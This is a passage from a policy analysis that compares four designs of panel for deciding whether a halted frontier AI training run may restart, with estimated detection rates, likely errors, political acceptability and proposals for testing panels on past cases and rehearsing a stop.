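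If the panel refused the restart, Company C would dispute the decision by citing the members' inexperience, and Washington might agree. An approval would draw fewer objections, though critics could still point to the six members with ties. The main argument for this panel, as for reserved seats, is that the people who would suffer from a mistake should help decide how much risk to take.

The witness panel has independent voters, who question company scientists and then decide without them. Governments strike names from the roster beforehand, but the limit on strikes leaves nine people with frontier experience, enough to fill seven seats. All seven would once have worked for a company, but none would still have a job, contract or shares there.

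Seven experienced members would have a 93% chance of noticing the new stage, and if they missed it, a specialist from a rival company might point it out. The panel is most likely to go wrong on problems that the members and the witnesses would both miss. Each round of written questions and signed answers would also delay the restart, even when the run is safe.

Few could credibly reject its verdict in advance. The US and Chinese governments would each have removed the people they distrusted most, though either might still object to a former employee of a company it had since fallen out with. Company C would object if a competitor's specialist had raised the decisive point, but it could check that point against its own records.

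This design is about six percentage points less likely to catch the flaw than the expert panel, but it removes all the current ties, which seems a good trade. It is also the hardest to staff, because its seven experienced members would come from the same small pool as the technical staff. If it could fill only three of those seats, the chance of catching the flaw would fall to 73%.

| | Expert panel | No-ties panel | Representative panel | Witness panel |
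|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members with frontier experience | 14 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Members with company ties | 18 | 0 | 6 | 7, all in the past |
| Chance of noticing the flaw | 99% | 22% | 61% | 93% |
| Most likely error | Approving the flawed request, through sympathy | Refusing the sound request | Approving the flawed request, through deference | Missing what witnesses and members all overlook |
| Who would reject an approval | China, states without developers, much of the public | Few at first | Critics of the six members' ties | A government at odds with a member's old employer |
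| Who would reject a refusal | Company C | Company C and the United States | Company C, perhaps the United States | Company C, if a rival's evidence decided it |

### Checks before the first real decision

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop AI systems is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. The same applies to a panel's judgment. States could test both before the body receives its first request.

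The most direct way to test a panel's judgment is to give it cases with known answers. The companies have records of runs they finished before the halt. Staff could show the panel each file up to the point where it would have had to decide, then ask for a verdict. Unpublished runs would work best, because members would recognise the famous ones. Anyone who had worked at the company that did a run would sit out of that case. The halt agreement would have to require companies to hand over files on runs that went badly.

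Suppose the panel judges 20 cases, ten flawed and ten sound, and passes if it gets at least eight of each right. A panel that refused everything would fail, and one that guessed would pass about three times in a thousand. A panel with a 90% chance of judging each case correctly would pass 86% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would pass 15% of the time. At two days a case, the test would take eight working weeks.

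Passing would show that the panel can recognise the kinds of mistake companies have already made, but it would be weaker evidence that the panel could recognise mistakes involving a model stronger than any in the files.

States could use the same 20 cases to compare the designs. Current company staff could sit on a trial version of the expert panel, because its votes would have no effect. The comparison would replace the guessed 30% and 1% with measured figures.

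After that, the body could also give each real request to a second panel. A no-ties panel would suit this job because it would need none of the scarce training scientists. The two panels would read the same file without talking to each other, and only the witness panel's vote would count. If each panel was right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time. If they always agreed, they might be making the same mistakes or relying on the same staff summary.

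Disagreements would be more useful. If the witness panel approved a run that the no-ties panel had refused, the staff would have to identify the claim the no-ties panel couldn't check, and other governments would know which part of the approval depended on testimony from people with frontier experience. Paying 25 extra members $250,000 each would cost $6.25 million a year, about 7% of AISI's budget.

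The body should also rehearse stopping a run. It could order a pause in a small run that the halt allows, while observers from several governments time how long the chips take to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long a system takes to build alongside how long it takes to check. If Company C could train each tenth of its run in a week but the staff needed a month to test the result, the company would have to wait about three weeks between stages. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against scoring a body by how often it stops something, and think a better measure is how many decisions change after a challenge.

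Researchers could also test trust in advance by repeating Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg's experiment with descriptions of the four panels in place of the sentences about the UN. In the original experiment, about 800 people per description were enough to detect a rise of 0.26 points.

The trial cases could test governments' willingness to comply better than a survey could. After each trial verdict, and before learning the right answer, every government could state in writing whether it would have complied and, if not, why. If a government objected only when a former employee of a rival country's company had voted yes, that would be clear before any real run depended on its compliance.
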